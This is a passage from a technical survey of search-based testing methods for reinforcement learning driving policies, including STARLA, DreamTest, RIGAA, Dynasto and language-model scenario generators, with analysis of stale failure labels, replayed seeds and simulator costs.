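A tester can avoid out-of-date failures by recording new runs of the finished policy. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called STARLA. STARLA's population consists of whole episodes, each a sequence of states and actions, and the first generation is 1,500 random runs of the trained policy.

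STARLA still uses the training log, because it needs examples of failures to train its fault predictor. It combines the 1,500 runs with a sample of the $n$ training episodes. It picks episode $i$ with probability proportional to $i$, so the last episode is $n$ times as likely to be chosen as the first.

The predictor can't learn from raw states, because there are too many and few of them recur. STARLA therefore groups states that the policy evaluates similarly. The policies it tests estimate the future reward of each available action, and two states belong to the same group if their estimates fall in the same ranges for every action. In one task, this reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035 groups, and the predictor then classified 97% of episodes correctly. Its accuracy was 63% when the ranges were so narrow that there were nearly as many groups as states, and 77% when there were only four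 groups.

STARLA minimises three fitness functions at once:

- The total reward of the episode, since a low reward often goes with unsafe behaviour.
- One minus the predicted probability of a fault.
- The policy's certainty, measured as the average gap between the probabilities of its best and second-best actions. Where the gap is small, a slight change may tip the policy into a different action.

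Selection favours the best episodes on each function separately, and an archive keeps every episode that passes the threshold on at least one function.

Crossover joins the first part of one episode to the last part of another at a point where both pass through the same group of states. The policy might never produce the resulting episode, so STARLA runs the final episodes in the simulator. If the policy departs from the planned sequence, STARLA replaces the state it reached with the one from the planned episode, and discards the episode if the policy still chooses a different action. Zolfagharian and colleagues report that the swapped states were usually very similar, but a failure that depends on a swap is still weaker evidence than one the policy reaches without it.

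They tested STARLA on two standard toy problems. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole and fails if it leaves its track. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill and fails if it goes over the opposite hill. The averages below are for the number of failures found with the same number of simulator runs.

| Task | Simulator runs | STARLA | Random testing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
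| Cart-Pole, first 1,500 runs free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole, all runs counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car, first runs free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car, all runs counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

All four differences are statistically significant. But the Cart-Pole policy failed in a third of random test runs, so these failures are not rare, and Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer in real systems. If a policy failed once in 100,000 runs, the first 1,500 runs would contain 0.015 failures on average. The predictor would have to learn from the training log alone, so STARLA would depend on the old failures just as Indago does.

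### DreamTest: simulating the episode inside a learned model

Indago's classifier predicts the outcome directly from the scenario and ignores what happened in between. Training logs usually also record what the policy observed and did at each step. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this record in a surrogate model of the same name.

DreamTest trains a world model, a neural network that predicts what happens next from the current state and action. It also learns to imitate the policy's actions. Given a new scenario, it sets up a starting state, then predicts the policy's action and the resulting state at each step until the episode ends, without running the simulator or the policy. Because the outcome is uncertain, it simulates $K$ versions of the episode and averages them.

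At each step $t$, the model outputs the probability $d_t$ that the episode ends there, given that it has lasted so far, and the probability $y_t$ that an ending there would be a failure. The score of one simulated episode is

$$s = \sum_t S_{t-1}\, d_t\, y_t,$$

where $S_{t-1}$ is the probability that the episode has lasted through step $t-1$. Take an episode of at most three steps, with $d = 0.1, 0.5, 1$ and $y = 0.2, 0.9, 0.4$. It ends at the first step with probability 0.1, at the second with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and at the third with the remaining 0.45. The score is $0.02 + 0.405 + 0.18$, or about 0.61.

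To test whether the simulated episodes caused the improvement, Xu and colleagues trained the same network and scored scenarios without them. They measured average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. Without the simulated episodes, average precision fell from 0.39 to 0.18 on DonkeyCar and from 0.16 to 0.12 on Parking. It barely changed on Humanoid, probably because the robot's starting posture largely determines whether it will fall.

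They then compared DreamTest with five simpler surrogates on Indago's three test beds. They combined each surrogate with ranking and a seeded genetic algorithm, and with seeded hill climbing where the surrogate allowed it. Each method proposed 50 tests, which they ran once each in the simulator, and they repeated the whole experiment ten times. The strongest versions were ensembles, which averaged ten separately trained models.

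They counted only novel failures. A test that the policy fails is novel if, after every number is rounded to four decimal places, it doesn't match any scenario that the log records as a failure.

| Test bed | DreamTest with its best search | Best competing combination | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 (hill climbing) | 11.2 | 29% | 0.019 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 (ranking) | 17.6 | 22% | 0.10 |
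| DonkeyCar | 12.2 (ranking) | 6.8 | 79% | 0.005 |

The gains are significant at the 0.05 level on Parking and DonkeyCar but not on Humanoid. Random testing found fewer than one novel failure in 50 tests on Parking and DonkeyCar. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) keeps Indago's seeds and surrogate but adds diversity as a second objective. The resulting method, Indago-Nexus, found 5.7 novel failures on Parking.

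The table somewhat overstates the results a tester could expect, because it uses the search that turned out best for each side, whereas a tester would have to choose beforehand. With ranking, DreamTest's ensemble beat every other surrogate ensemble on all three test beds. With the genetic algorithm, it found fewer novel failures than an ensemble of Indago-style classifiers on Parking (10.1 against 11.2) and DonkeyCar (3.8 against 5.5), though neither difference is significant.

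### Recorded failures go stale

Xu and colleagues make two criticisms of earlier evaluations, and both apply to any search that starts from a training log. One is that the labels in the log are out of date. Each recorded failure came from the policy at that point in training, but earlier studies scored their surrogates as if the final policy would fail in the same case.

To see how much this matters, they ran most of the logged scenarios again with the final policy. On Parking, only 91 of 4,547 labels (2%) changed, but most of the changes were among the few recorded failures. The log has a failure rate of 2.6%, so about 118 of the scenarios they ran again were recorded failures. The final policy passed 71 of those, so roughly 60% of the recorded failures were stale. The same calculation works for the other two test beds.

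| Test bed | Recorded failures run again | Now pass | Recorded passes run again | Now fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | about 118 | 71 (60%) | about 4,430 | 20 (0.5%) |
| Humanoid | about 743 | 439 (59%) | about 9,920 | 406 (4%) |
| DonkeyCar | about 592 | 227 (38%) | about 4,570 | 291 (6%) |

These numbers also directly support the assumption behind the approach. The log is a far better place to start the search than random scenarios, even though many of its labels are out of date. On Parking, the final policy still fails on 40% of the recorded failures, compared with 0.5% of the recorded passes. On the other two test beds, it is about ten times as likely to fail on a recorded failure as on a recorded pass.

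However, the training record is an incomplete guide to the policy's current failures. On Humanoid, more than half of the scenarios the policy now fails were recorded as passes during training, so a search seeded only with recorded failures would start without them.

Some of these changes have causes other than learning. On Parking, many more labels changed from fail to pass than from pass to fail, as expected from a policy that kept improving. On Humanoid, the two numbers are almost equal. Biagiola and Tonella found the Humanoid simulator non-deterministic, so some scenarios there probably fail on one run and pass on the next. They ran each Humanoid and DonkeyCar test ten times and counted a failure only if the policy failed more than half of the runs. Xu and colleagues ran each test once, so their counts are noisier.

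Correcting the stale labels lowered DreamTest's measured accuracy on Parking from 0.16 to 0.12 and the Indago-style classifier's from 0.07 to 0.06. DreamTest stayed ahead on all three test beds.

### Seeded searches replay known failures

The other criticism is that a search seeded with recorded failures may return the same failures. A genetic algorithm keeps its fittest candidates, and a recorded failure often starts with a very high predicted chance of failure. If no mutated version scores higher, the seed survives to the end and the search proposes it as a new test. When the policy fails that test, an ordinary count of failures includes it as a discovery.

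This happened on a large scale on DonkeyCar. The genetic algorithm guided by the DreamTest ensemble produced 36.8 failures per 50 tests, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the log and only 3.8 were novel. Ranking fresh candidates with the same ensemble found 12.2.

Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest's accuracy may be part of the problem. It identifies the dangerous region around a seed so precisely that the search stays there, while a less accurate surrogate gives noisier scores that let the search drift away. The rules for valid roads may also contribute. Xu and colleagues found that hill climbing on DonkeyCar often failed to build a valid road near a seed, and when no valid variations remain, the search has only the original road.

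Indago's best result came from a seeded genetic algorithm, which found 42 failures per 100 tests on DonkeyCar, compared with 5 from a random start. That count did not exclude replays of failures already in the training log. Xu and colleagues combined a single classifier of Indago's type with a seeded genetic algorithm and found 0.4 novel failures in 50 tests. This suggests that many of Indago's 42 failures were already in the log, although the comparison is not exact because they retuned the classifier and changed the search budget.

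The seeds helped on Parking. With the DreamTest ensemble, hill climbing found 14.5 novel failures, the genetic algorithm found 10.1, and ranking found 6.6. On Humanoid, all three methods found about 20.

This is close to the opposite of what Biagiola and Tonella concluded. They argued that seeds should matter most on DonkeyCar, where strict rules make it slow to generate valid roads at random, and less on Parking, where random scenarios are quick to produce. They may well be right about speed, but speed matters less when a tester can choose from a ranked pool of 3,000 candidates, as Xu and colleagues could. The surrogate's accuracy probably matters more. With corrected labels, DreamTest's average precision was 0.42 on DonkeyCar and 0.12 on Parking. A tester can trust the top of a ranked list if the surrogate is accurate; otherwise, it helps to stay close to scenarios that are known to have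 caused trouble.

That explanation is tentative because it is based on only three test beds. A tester with a new policy can't tell in advance which search will find more novel failures, so it makes sense to divide the first few dozen tests between ranking and a seeded search and compare the results.

### Checking the seeds and the count

Before starting the search, the tester should run the recorded failures again on the final policy. Rerunning the 132 failures in the Parking log that Xu and colleagues used would take only a little over two hours, at a minute each. If the simulator is random, each failure needs several runs.

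The tester should report the seeds that still fail as known failures, because they are real defects but the search did not find them. The seeds that now pass are still useful as starting points, since a small change may bring the failure back, but the tester should correct their labels before training the surrogate. Otherwise the surrogate will keep giving high scores to scenarios that the policy already handles.

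During the search, the program should compare each proposed test with the known failures and reject any match before it reaches the simulator. On DonkeyCar, this would have freed 33 of the genetic algorithm's 50 tests for something new. The final report should give separate counts of novel failures and replays, and comparisons between methods should use only the novel failures.

Counting only novel failures excludes exact copies but still includes near-copies. Under the four-decimal rule, a parking scenario whose starting heading changes from 0.500 to 0.501 counts as novel, even if the car hits the same parked vehicle in the same way. Xu and colleagues therefore also grouped the failures by how the policy behaved, and DreamTest generally covered more groups than the other surrogates.

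## Starting the search from a second trained controller

A training log covers the history of one policy, and some driving systems have no log because engineers wrote their driving rules by hand. A tester can instead train a second controller to produce hard tests and give its output to a genetic algorithm. Two methods from the same group at Polytechnique Montréal, RIGAA and Dynasto, do this. In RIGAA, the trained controller builds roads, and some of them go into the genetic algorithm's first population. In Dynasto, the trained controller drives the other car, and the genetic algorithm reuses recordings of its driving.

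### How RIGAA's road builder learns

The road builder is a small neural network trained with reinforcement learning. It starts from one random segment and adds more, choosing the type, length and angle of each. An episode ends when the road has 30 segments or becomes invalid.

The builder needs a score after every segment, and Humeniuk and colleagues trained it for 2.5 million steps. A simulator run takes 10 to 40 seconds, so they used a stand-in score that takes about a hundredth of a second to compute. A few equations move a model car along the road, and the score is the furthest it strays:

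$$R_s = \max_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the car and the nearest point of the road at update $i$. The model car covers about 10 m between steering updates, so it runs wide on sharp bends. They chose its settings so that its path would match the paths of the simulated car as closely as possible.

The reward for each valid step is $R_s$ plus three bonuses. The bonuses are the improvement in $R_s$ since the previous step, another $R_s$ if it is above 5, and 1 point for a segment length or angle the builder has not used before. A new turn that raises $R_s$ from 4 to 6 therefore earns $6 + 2 + 6 + 1 = 15$ points. One that raises it from 3 to 4 earns $4 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6$.

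Without the bonus for new segments, a builder that finds one hard road gains little by trying others. Humeniuk and colleagues also had to adjust the entropy coefficient, which controls how much the training rewards random choices. At the default value of zero, the builder kept repeating one sequence of segments. When they set it too high, training became unstable and the builder sometimes did no better than chance.

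In the simulator, the trained builder's roads pushed an average of 66% of the car out of its lane at the worst moment, compared with 35% for random roads. They were also more alike. RIGAA measures the difference between two roads as

$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{segments in common}}{\text{distinct segments in total}},$$

counting two segments as the same if their type, length and angle are close enough. The average was 0.84 for the builder's roads and 0.96 for random ones. For two roads of ten segments each, that means about three segments in common instead of one.

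The builder is trained without the vehicle under test. It learns which roads are hard for the model car, so a tester can reuse it on any lane-keeping system, but it learns nothing about the weaknesses of a particular one. A training log can reveal those weaknesses but can't be reused across systems. The road tests used the simulator's built-in driver, a conventional planner that knows the whole road in advance, so their results are not direct evidence about learned policies. Humeniuk and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot in a maze, whose walking policy was trained with reinforcement learning.

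### Mixing built roads with random ones

The search itself is a standard genetic algorithm with two scores:

1. Fill each place in the first population with a road from the builder with probability 0.4, and otherwise with a random road.
2. Run every road in the simulator. Record how far the car left its lane and how different the road is, on average, from the five highest-scoring roads.
3. Choose parents through small tournaments. Apply crossover with probability 0.9 and mutation with probability 0.4.
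4. Remove one road from any pair whose difference $D$ is below 0.2. Then pool parents and children and keep the best, favouring roads that no other road beats on both scores.
5. When time runs out, take the 30 best roads as the test suite.

In the simulator experiments, the population held 50 roads and each generation added 10. Two hours at 10 to 40 seconds per run allows 180 to 720 runs, or roughly 13 to 67 generations.

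| After two hours | Random search | Genetic algorithm, random start | Genetic algorithm, 40% built roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the 30 roads | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Best road found | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Average difference between roads | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Failures found | – | 20.6 | 25.7 |

The last two columns differ only in the first population, so comparing them isolates the effect of the learned start. It raised the average score by about 12% and the number of failures by about 25%. The failure count rose more because a test counts as a failure only if it scores above 0.85, and the learned start moved the average from below that threshold to above it. The 25% figure is the comparison with AmbieGen mentioned earlier, since AmbieGen is the same algorithm with a random start. The paper's introduction and conclusions give 23.6%, but its averages work out to 24.6%.

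The genetic algorithm contributed much more than the builder. Random roads averaged 0.35, evolution from a random start produced suites averaging 0.81, and the built roads added another 0.10. The drop in diversity from 0.81 to 0.75 was not statistically significant, but with about ten runs of each method, a real drop of that size could easily go undetected.

The learned start did not improve the best road, but the comparison is weak because the score can't go above 1 and the random start had already reached 0.97. The learned start found harder tests on measures that left more room for improvement. Humeniuk and colleagues also ran the road search on the stand-in score, which has no upper limit. The best road averaged 11.2 with the learned start and 9.9 without it, although this comparison favours the learned start because its builder was trained on the same score.

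The maze gives better evidence because the score there depended on the robot's own performance. On average, the robot completed about 1/13 of its route in the hardest maze found from a random start and about 1/16 with the learned start, a significant difference. The maze builder had learned to use mostly horizontal walls. The genetic algorithm then improved on that pattern and produced the hardest maze in the study, which searches from a random start never found.

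A learned start therefore helps most when a tester wants many failing tests from a short search, or when hard tests follow a pattern that random generation rarely produces. In the road experiment, even random search found a road scoring 0.92 on average, so a learned start was not needed to find a first failure. Humeniuk and colleagues did not try the builder on a system that fails only once in many thousands of roads.

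### How much of the population to seed

To choose the share of built roads, Humeniuk and colleagues tried five values between 20% and 100%. The table gives the average stand-in score of the final roads. The figure for 0% comes from a separate experiment with the same population size and search budget.

| Share of built roads | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.38 | 8.98 | 9.08 | 9.05 | 8.84 | 9.12 |

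The share of built roads in the starting population hardly matters as long as there are some, most likely because selection copies good segments quickly. If 30 of 150 roads start well ahead of the rest, they win most of the tournaments and their segments soon spread through the population. Filling the whole population with built roads also did no harm, probably because the builder's roads were already quite varied.

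Each of these searches scored 65,000 roads, about a hundred times as many as a two-hour search in the simulator could. A larger share might matter more in a search of only a dozen generations, where good segments have less time to spread. Humeniuk and colleagues chose 40%, following textbook advice to keep the first population balanced. The maze results slightly favour larger shares, with the average score rising from 206 at 20% to 214 at 100%.

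### Dynasto's recorded adversary

Dynasto's trained controller is an adversary on a two-lane highway. At each of up to 40 steps, it observes the positions and speeds of both cars and picks one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Its reward includes the validity rules described earlier, so it earns the large bonus only for crashes the policy could have avoided. It trains from a narrow range of starts, in which both cars drive straight at 25 m/s and the adversary is 32 to 80 m ahead.

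When a run ends in a valid failure, Dynasto saves the action the adversary took at each step. The genetic algorithm then replays those actions from a wider range of starting conditions, while the policy drives as usual.

Ten of the eleven genes describe the start, and the eleventh selects the recording. With 120 recordings numbered 0 to 119, a gene value of 0.40 gives $0.40 \times 119 = 47.6$, which rounds to recording 48. The first population is entirely random, so the adversary's training affects the search only through the eleventh gene.

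The eleventh gene does not suit the mutation rule. A small change in speed gives a similar scenario, but if mutation raises the eleventh gene from 0.40 to 0.42, Dynasto plays recording 50 instead of 48, and the two may have nothing in common. Crossover has the same problem, because it places children's values near those of their parents. It would make more sense to copy the recording's number unchanged from one parent, or to number the recordings so that similar ones are next to each other.

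Humeniuk and colleagues gave Dynasto 4,000 runs, with 3,000 for training the adversary and 1,000 for the genetic algorithm. With a population of 100, those 1,000 runs are enough for about ten generations.

### What each percentage compares

The Dynasto paper tested two small policies that had learned to drive fast, avoid collisions and keep right. One had trained with a single other car on the road, and the second with four cautious cars. The percentages in the paper vary because they come from different comparisons, and some apply to only one of these policies. The table shows how many more valid failures Dynasto found than each alternative when each method had 4,000 runs.

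| Alternative | Policy trained with one car | Policy trained with four cars |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary alone | 60% to 70% (overall summary) | about 78% (detailed results) |
| Adversary and starting conditions developed jointly | 11.4% | about 78% |
| Same recordings, random starting conditions | more, but no percentage given | 31% |

Several other percentages in the paper, from 10% to 70%, count failure modes instead of failures.

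Dynasto's gain over the adversary alone is larger than it looks, because it comes from only the last quarter of the budget. Suppose the adversary alone finds 100 failures in 4,000 runs and Dynasto finds 165. Dynasto's first 3,000 runs train the adversary in almost the same way, so they should account for no more than about 100 failures. That leaves at least about 65 from the last 1,000 runs, compared with an average of 25 per 1,000 for the adversary alone.

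Part of that gain probably comes from the wider range of starting positions. The counts exclude near-duplicates, and an adversary that always starts from similar positions tends to cause similar crashes.

Comparing Dynasto with the random version shows how much the genetic algorithm adds to the recordings. For the policy trained with four cars, Dynasto found 78% more failures than the adversary alone and 31% more than the random version. Random starts therefore found about 36% more failures than the adversary alone ($1.78/1.31 \approx 1.36$), but that difference was not statistically significant. On this policy, the recordings helped reliably only when the genetic algorithm chose the starting conditions. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many failure modes they found.

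The paper does not test a genetic search over starting conditions with an ordinary driver in the other car, so we can't tell how many of the extra failures needed a trained adversary.

### Training first or evolving together

In the joint version, the genetic algorithm proposes starting conditions while the adversary is still learning. The algorithm has only ten genes because there are no recordings yet. The joint version found significantly more failures than the adversary alone, and nearly as many as Dynasto, for the policy trained with one car, but it gave no significant improvement for the policy trained with four cars.

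Humeniuk and colleagues found that the joint version was less stable than Dynasto and more sensitive to how a run began, although it found more failures in some runs. They attribute Dynasto's consistency to improving one part at a time.

This probably happens because each part keeps changing the conditions the other is adapting to. A starting position may score well because the adversary currently tends to brake hard. By the next generation, the adversary may have switched to cutting in, which makes the old score unreliable. The adversary also has to learn from starting positions that shift whenever the population changes. Training the adversary first avoids both problems, because the recordings stay fixed while the genetic algorithm runs.

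### Replayed actions cannot react

The drawback of fixed recordings is that the adversary no longer responds to the policy. Suppose it originally changed lane at step 12, when it was 20 m ahead. If the new start puts the cars 15 m closer together, the same action becomes a cut-in at 5 m, and the crash is invalid. If they start 40 m further apart, the lane change is harmless. If the adversary starts in the left lane, there is no lane for a recorded move to the left. The genetic algorithm can therefore find only starts where the recorded timing still works.

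In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) argue against fixed sequences for this reason. In their example, a pursuer on a grid traps its target by moving three cells up and two to the left, but the same five moves may fail from other starting positions.

Qin and colleagues trained a pursuer that reacts instead of replaying a sequence of moves. On a four-by-four grid, it caught the target from 68% of starting positions, compared with about 10% for pursuers that moved at random. On a ten-by-ten grid, the same pursuer succeeded from 9% of starts, compared with 0.3% for a random one. It also did slightly better when the target moved three or four cells at a time than when it moved two, as it had in training. A tester might therefore be able to reuse a reacting adversary after changing the policy. However, they did not measure how often replayed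 sequences succeed, so these results don't show how much Dynasto loses by replaying.

They also prove a condition under which a reacting adversary will succeed from a new start. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can estimate its value at a start, meaning the discounted reward it expects from there. Suppose the policy fails from one start by a margin $\tau$, and the adversary's value at a new start differs by less than $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the adversary still obeys its driving rules from the new start, and the policy fails by at least

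$$\tau - \frac{\delta}{\gamma^T},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ is the length of the run. With Dynasto's $\gamma = 0.95$ and $T = 40$, $1/\gamma^T$ is about 7.8, so a difference of 0.1 in value could remove 0.78 of the margin. The proof assumes a perfectly trained adversary that receives its reward only at the end of a run, so it does not apply to Dynasto directly.

A tester may still be able to use the adversary's value estimates to discard unpromising starts before running the simulator, although Dynasto does not do this. On the grid, Qin and colleagues took five starts from which the target had been caught and looked for others with a similar value. The pursuer won from 97% of the starts whose values differed by less than 1, and from all of those whose values differed by less than 0.01.

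Replaying does give the genetic algorithm a steadier score, because the adversary does the same thing each time a candidate runs. A reacting adversary might also do badly from Dynasto's wider range of starts, since it trained on a narrower one. A direct test would let the trained adversary drive live from those starts for the same 1,000 runs.

Replay can also exaggerate a failure, because the recorded car can't react. In several of the patterns Humeniuk and colleagues describe, the policy cuts in too closely and the adversary hits it from behind. The policy is at fault, but a human driver in the other car might have braked in time. Rerunning each failure with an ordinary, reacting driver in that car would separate the crashes that still happen from those that become near misses.

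The evidence for Dynasto comes from tests with only one other car on a two-lane road, using two small policies that fail often. About 200 distinct failures in 4,000 runs is a rate of 5%, far higher than the one in 100,000 that makes random testing impractical. An adversary facing a much more reliable policy would rarely earn the 30-point bonus for a valid crash, and might finish training with few or no recordings.

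### Language models as a source of scenarios

RIGAA and Dynasto both need a training run before the search can begin. A language model is already trained, on text that includes many descriptions of traffic, so a tester can ask it for starting scenarios.

Some earlier versions date from 2024. In *LeGEND* (2024), a language model helps generate scenarios in general terms, and a genetic search then sets the exact positions and manoeuvres. The search's crossover swaps a whole car, with its starting position and manoeuvres, between two scenarios. *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2024) starts with ordinary, accident-free traffic videos. A model that handles both images and text turns each video into a runnable scenario, and a search then varies the scenario to find where the driving system behaves differently from human drivers. *Generative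 AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a system in which a language model rewrites scenarios from a database. The system scores the results for danger and variety to choose which scenarios to rewrite next.

In *An LLM-Empowered Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm For Multi-Component Deep Learning Systems*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the entire first population. The prompt describes the scenario format, the permitted values and what makes a good test, such as other vehicles disturbing the tested car's path from different lanes. It also includes worked examples, because language models do poorly with long lists of unfamiliar parameters.

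When the search gets stuck, the program uses the model again. It gives the model the scenarios that did and didn't cause failures, and prompts it for new ones that are likely to cause failures but differ from those already found. If the answers are too similar, the program prompts the model again. This addresses a problem that Xu and colleagues found on DonkeyCar, where a genetic algorithm that started from recorded failures mostly returned the same failures.

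Tian and colleagues report that their method finds safety violations faster than NSGA-II, the standard genetic algorithm that RIGAA also uses, and finds a wider variety of them. But their method changes selection, crossover and mutation as well as the starting population, making fitter scenarios more likely to breed and weaker ones more likely to mutate. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate how much of the gain comes from the language model.

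The same difficulty affects SLaFE, a method that looks for violations of traffic law instead of crashes. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how SLaFE uses a language model in two stages. The model first turns a law into a structured description of the moment someone breaks it, then converts that description into five fields, including where the violation happens and what the other road users must be doing. For a law about yielding to pedestrians, SLaFE builds a scenario with a route over a crosswalk and someone walking across it.

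A genetic search takes over from there, with the score

$$\frac{|R_D \cap R_T|}{|R_D|},$$

where $R_D$ is the area the car can reach from its current position and $R_T$ is the zone it must not enter. If the car can reach 120 m² of road and 30 m² of that is crosswalk, the score is 0.25. Mutation places other vehicles in the legal part of the area and clears the way into the forbidden part. That could make some tests unfair, since a car with no legal space left may have to break a rule.

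SLaFE also groups similar laws. When a scenario evolved for one law scores well on another law in the group, SLaFE adds it to the second law's population too. Liu and colleagues tested the driving system Apollo against ten Chinese and American laws. SLaFE found violations of all ten, taking an average of 5.1 minutes for each, compared with nine laws and 9.0 minutes for VioHawk, the best of six earlier tools.

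We can learn little about the language model from these results, because every tool received ten starting scenarios suited to each law. When Liu and colleagues turned off the sharing of scenarios between laws but kept everything else, SLaFE took 8.6 minutes per law and missed the same law as VioHawk. This sharing therefore accounts for most of SLaFE's lead.

Teach-to-Crash, by Ghazal and colleagues, replaces the genetic algorithm with two language models. A small model writes scenarios in batches of ten, and a stronger one advises it when the recent crash rate or the time to a crash stops improving. About 91% of Teach-to-Crash's scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for the genetic algorithm PAFOT, though PAFOT caused more collisions per simulated hour.

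The stronger model's advice did not raise the hit rate. At the higher of two speed settings, 92.6% of the scenarios written without advice caused a collision, against 90.8% of those written with it. Ghazal and colleagues point out that the advised scenarios produced 77% of all collisions in that setting, but those scenarios also made up 78% of the total. The comparison is slightly biased against the advice, because the stronger model gives it only when the search is going badly. To measure the advice's effect, a tester would have to let some stalled searches continue without it and compare them with stalled searches that received it.

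## What the search costs and when a learned start pays for itself

Most papers measure a search by its failures per simulator run. A tester also pays to train the starter (the surrogate, adversary or scenario builder behind a learned start), to query the surrogate and to review the failures. The total cost is

$$C = C_{\text{train}} + n\,t_{\text{run}} + q\,t_{\text{query}} + f\,t_{\text{review}},$$

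for $n$ simulator runs, $q$ surrogate queries and $f$ failures, each multiplied by the time it takes. The first three terms are computer time. The last is an engineer's time, which costs far more per hour.

Reviewing the crashes can take more time than any other step, but published comparisons rarely time it. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave six testing methods 12 hours each on CARLA, a detailed 3D driving simulator. The most productive method found an average of 291 crashes, but they fell into only two groups of similar behaviour. Random testing found 157 crashes in about six groups. At an assumed ten minutes per crash, reviewing them all would take about 48 hours for the most productive method and 26 hours for random testing.

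Software can do part of the review. Kang and colleagues ran a second, more reliable policy on the same scenarios and counted a crash only if the second policy completed the scenario. This removes impossible tests but requires extra simulator runs. It also removes any real failure that the two policies share.

### How long a run takes

Run times differ by a factor of several hundred. The table's times for CARLA and BipedalWalker (a toy task in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground) are the 12 hours divided by the number of random tests. The highway times come from *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026), which tested a driver-assistance controller in simulated traffic.

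| Test | Time per run | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DonkeyCar, steering by camera | about 30 to 35 s | Xu and colleagues |
| Lane keeping in the BeamNG simulator | 10 to 40 s | Humeniuk and colleagues |
| City driving in CARLA | about 18 s | Kang and colleagues |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 5 to 10 s | Humeniuk and colleagues |
| Highway traffic | 2 to 7 s | Chang and colleagues |
| BipedalWalker | about 0.1 s | Kang and colleagues |

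*XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ramai, 2025) gives a typical run time of 40 seconds and a maximum of five minutes for the parking task. That looks high, because Xu and colleagues completed 50 runs in 2 to 30 minutes on their three test beds, including half a minute of ranking, or about 2 to 35 seconds per run.

Simulators that run many scenarios at once on a graphics processor (GPU) are much faster. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports over a million steps per second for one of them, PufferDrive. The rate drops to about 46,000 on a single T4 GPU when it includes running and training the policy's network. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses a later version of PufferDrive, with each step covering a tenth of a second of driving.

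Speeds like these could make random testing practical even for very reliable policies. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), policies trained in the Gigaflow simulator drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. At 54 km/h, a simulator running in real time would take over six years to cover that distance. PufferDrive runs 46,000 steps per second. If each step moves one car, that is 69 km of driving per second, and 3 million km takes about 12 hours.

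The fastest simulators leave out some visual and physical detail. PufferDrive gives the policy a list of objects and road features, so it can't be used with a policy that steers by camera. The Gigapixel simulator (*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, 2026) adds camera images to PufferDrive, but with very simple lighting. Many fast simulators also simplify vehicle physics. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with simplified physics and then ran them with detailed physics that included tyres, suspension and friction. These policies reached their goals only 47.3% of the time, compared with 99.5% for policies trained with the detailed physics and run with the simplified version. Its simulator runs the detailed physics in parallel on the GPU and reaches 19,250 vehicle steps per second, 127 times as many as the same physics engine without this parallelism.

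A tester could use a fast simulator to screen scenarios and a detailed one to confirm the failures. Screening will miss failures that depend on what the fast simulator leaves out, such as a skid on a wet road.

Making the simulator more efficient also shortens the search. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a purpose-built version of the nuPlan driving simulator with over 100 times the throughput of a naive one. Chang and colleagues kept their simulator running instead of restarting it, which raised its speed by 83% on a small map and 6% on a large one. Such fixes are worth trying before training a starter, because they speed up every method without reducing accuracy.

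### The break-even budget

Suppose that training the starter costs as much as $T$ simulator runs, and that it raises the yield, the share of runs that end in a failure, from $r_0$ to $r_1$. With a total budget of $B$ runs, the ordinary search finds $r_0 B$ failures. The learned start has only $B - T$ runs left after training, and finds $r_1(B - T)$. It comes out ahead when

$$r_1(B - T) > r_0 B, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad B > \frac{T\,r_1}{r_1 - r_0}.$$

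On the parking task, random testing found 0.5 novel failures in 50 runs and DreamTest's best search found 14.5, so $r_0$ is 1% and $r_1$ is 29%. If training takes 1,000 runs, the break-even budget is $1{,}000 \times 0.29/0.28$, or about 1,036 runs, so the starter makes up for the runs used in training within about 36 runs after training ends.

When the gain is small, the break-even budget is much larger and very sensitive to the estimate of $r_1$. If the starter raises the yield from 1% to 1.2%, the break-even budget is $1{,}000 \times 1.2/0.2 = 6{,}000$ runs. If the true yield with the starter is 1.1%, it is 11,000 runs.

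The formula compares how many failures each method finds. For a tester who wants only one failure, the relevant comparison is how many runs each method takes to find it. Random testing takes $1/r_0$ runs on average, and the learned start takes $T + 1/r_1$. In the parking example, random testing takes 100 runs and the learned start takes about 1,003. For a policy that fails once in 100,000 scenarios, a learned start that raises the yield to one in 1,000 would find its first failure after about 2,000 runs, compared with 100,000 for random testing.

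Both calculations assume that a search finds failures at a constant rate. In practice, a genetic search improves as it runs, and any search slows down once it has found the easy failures.

### What a surrogate saves

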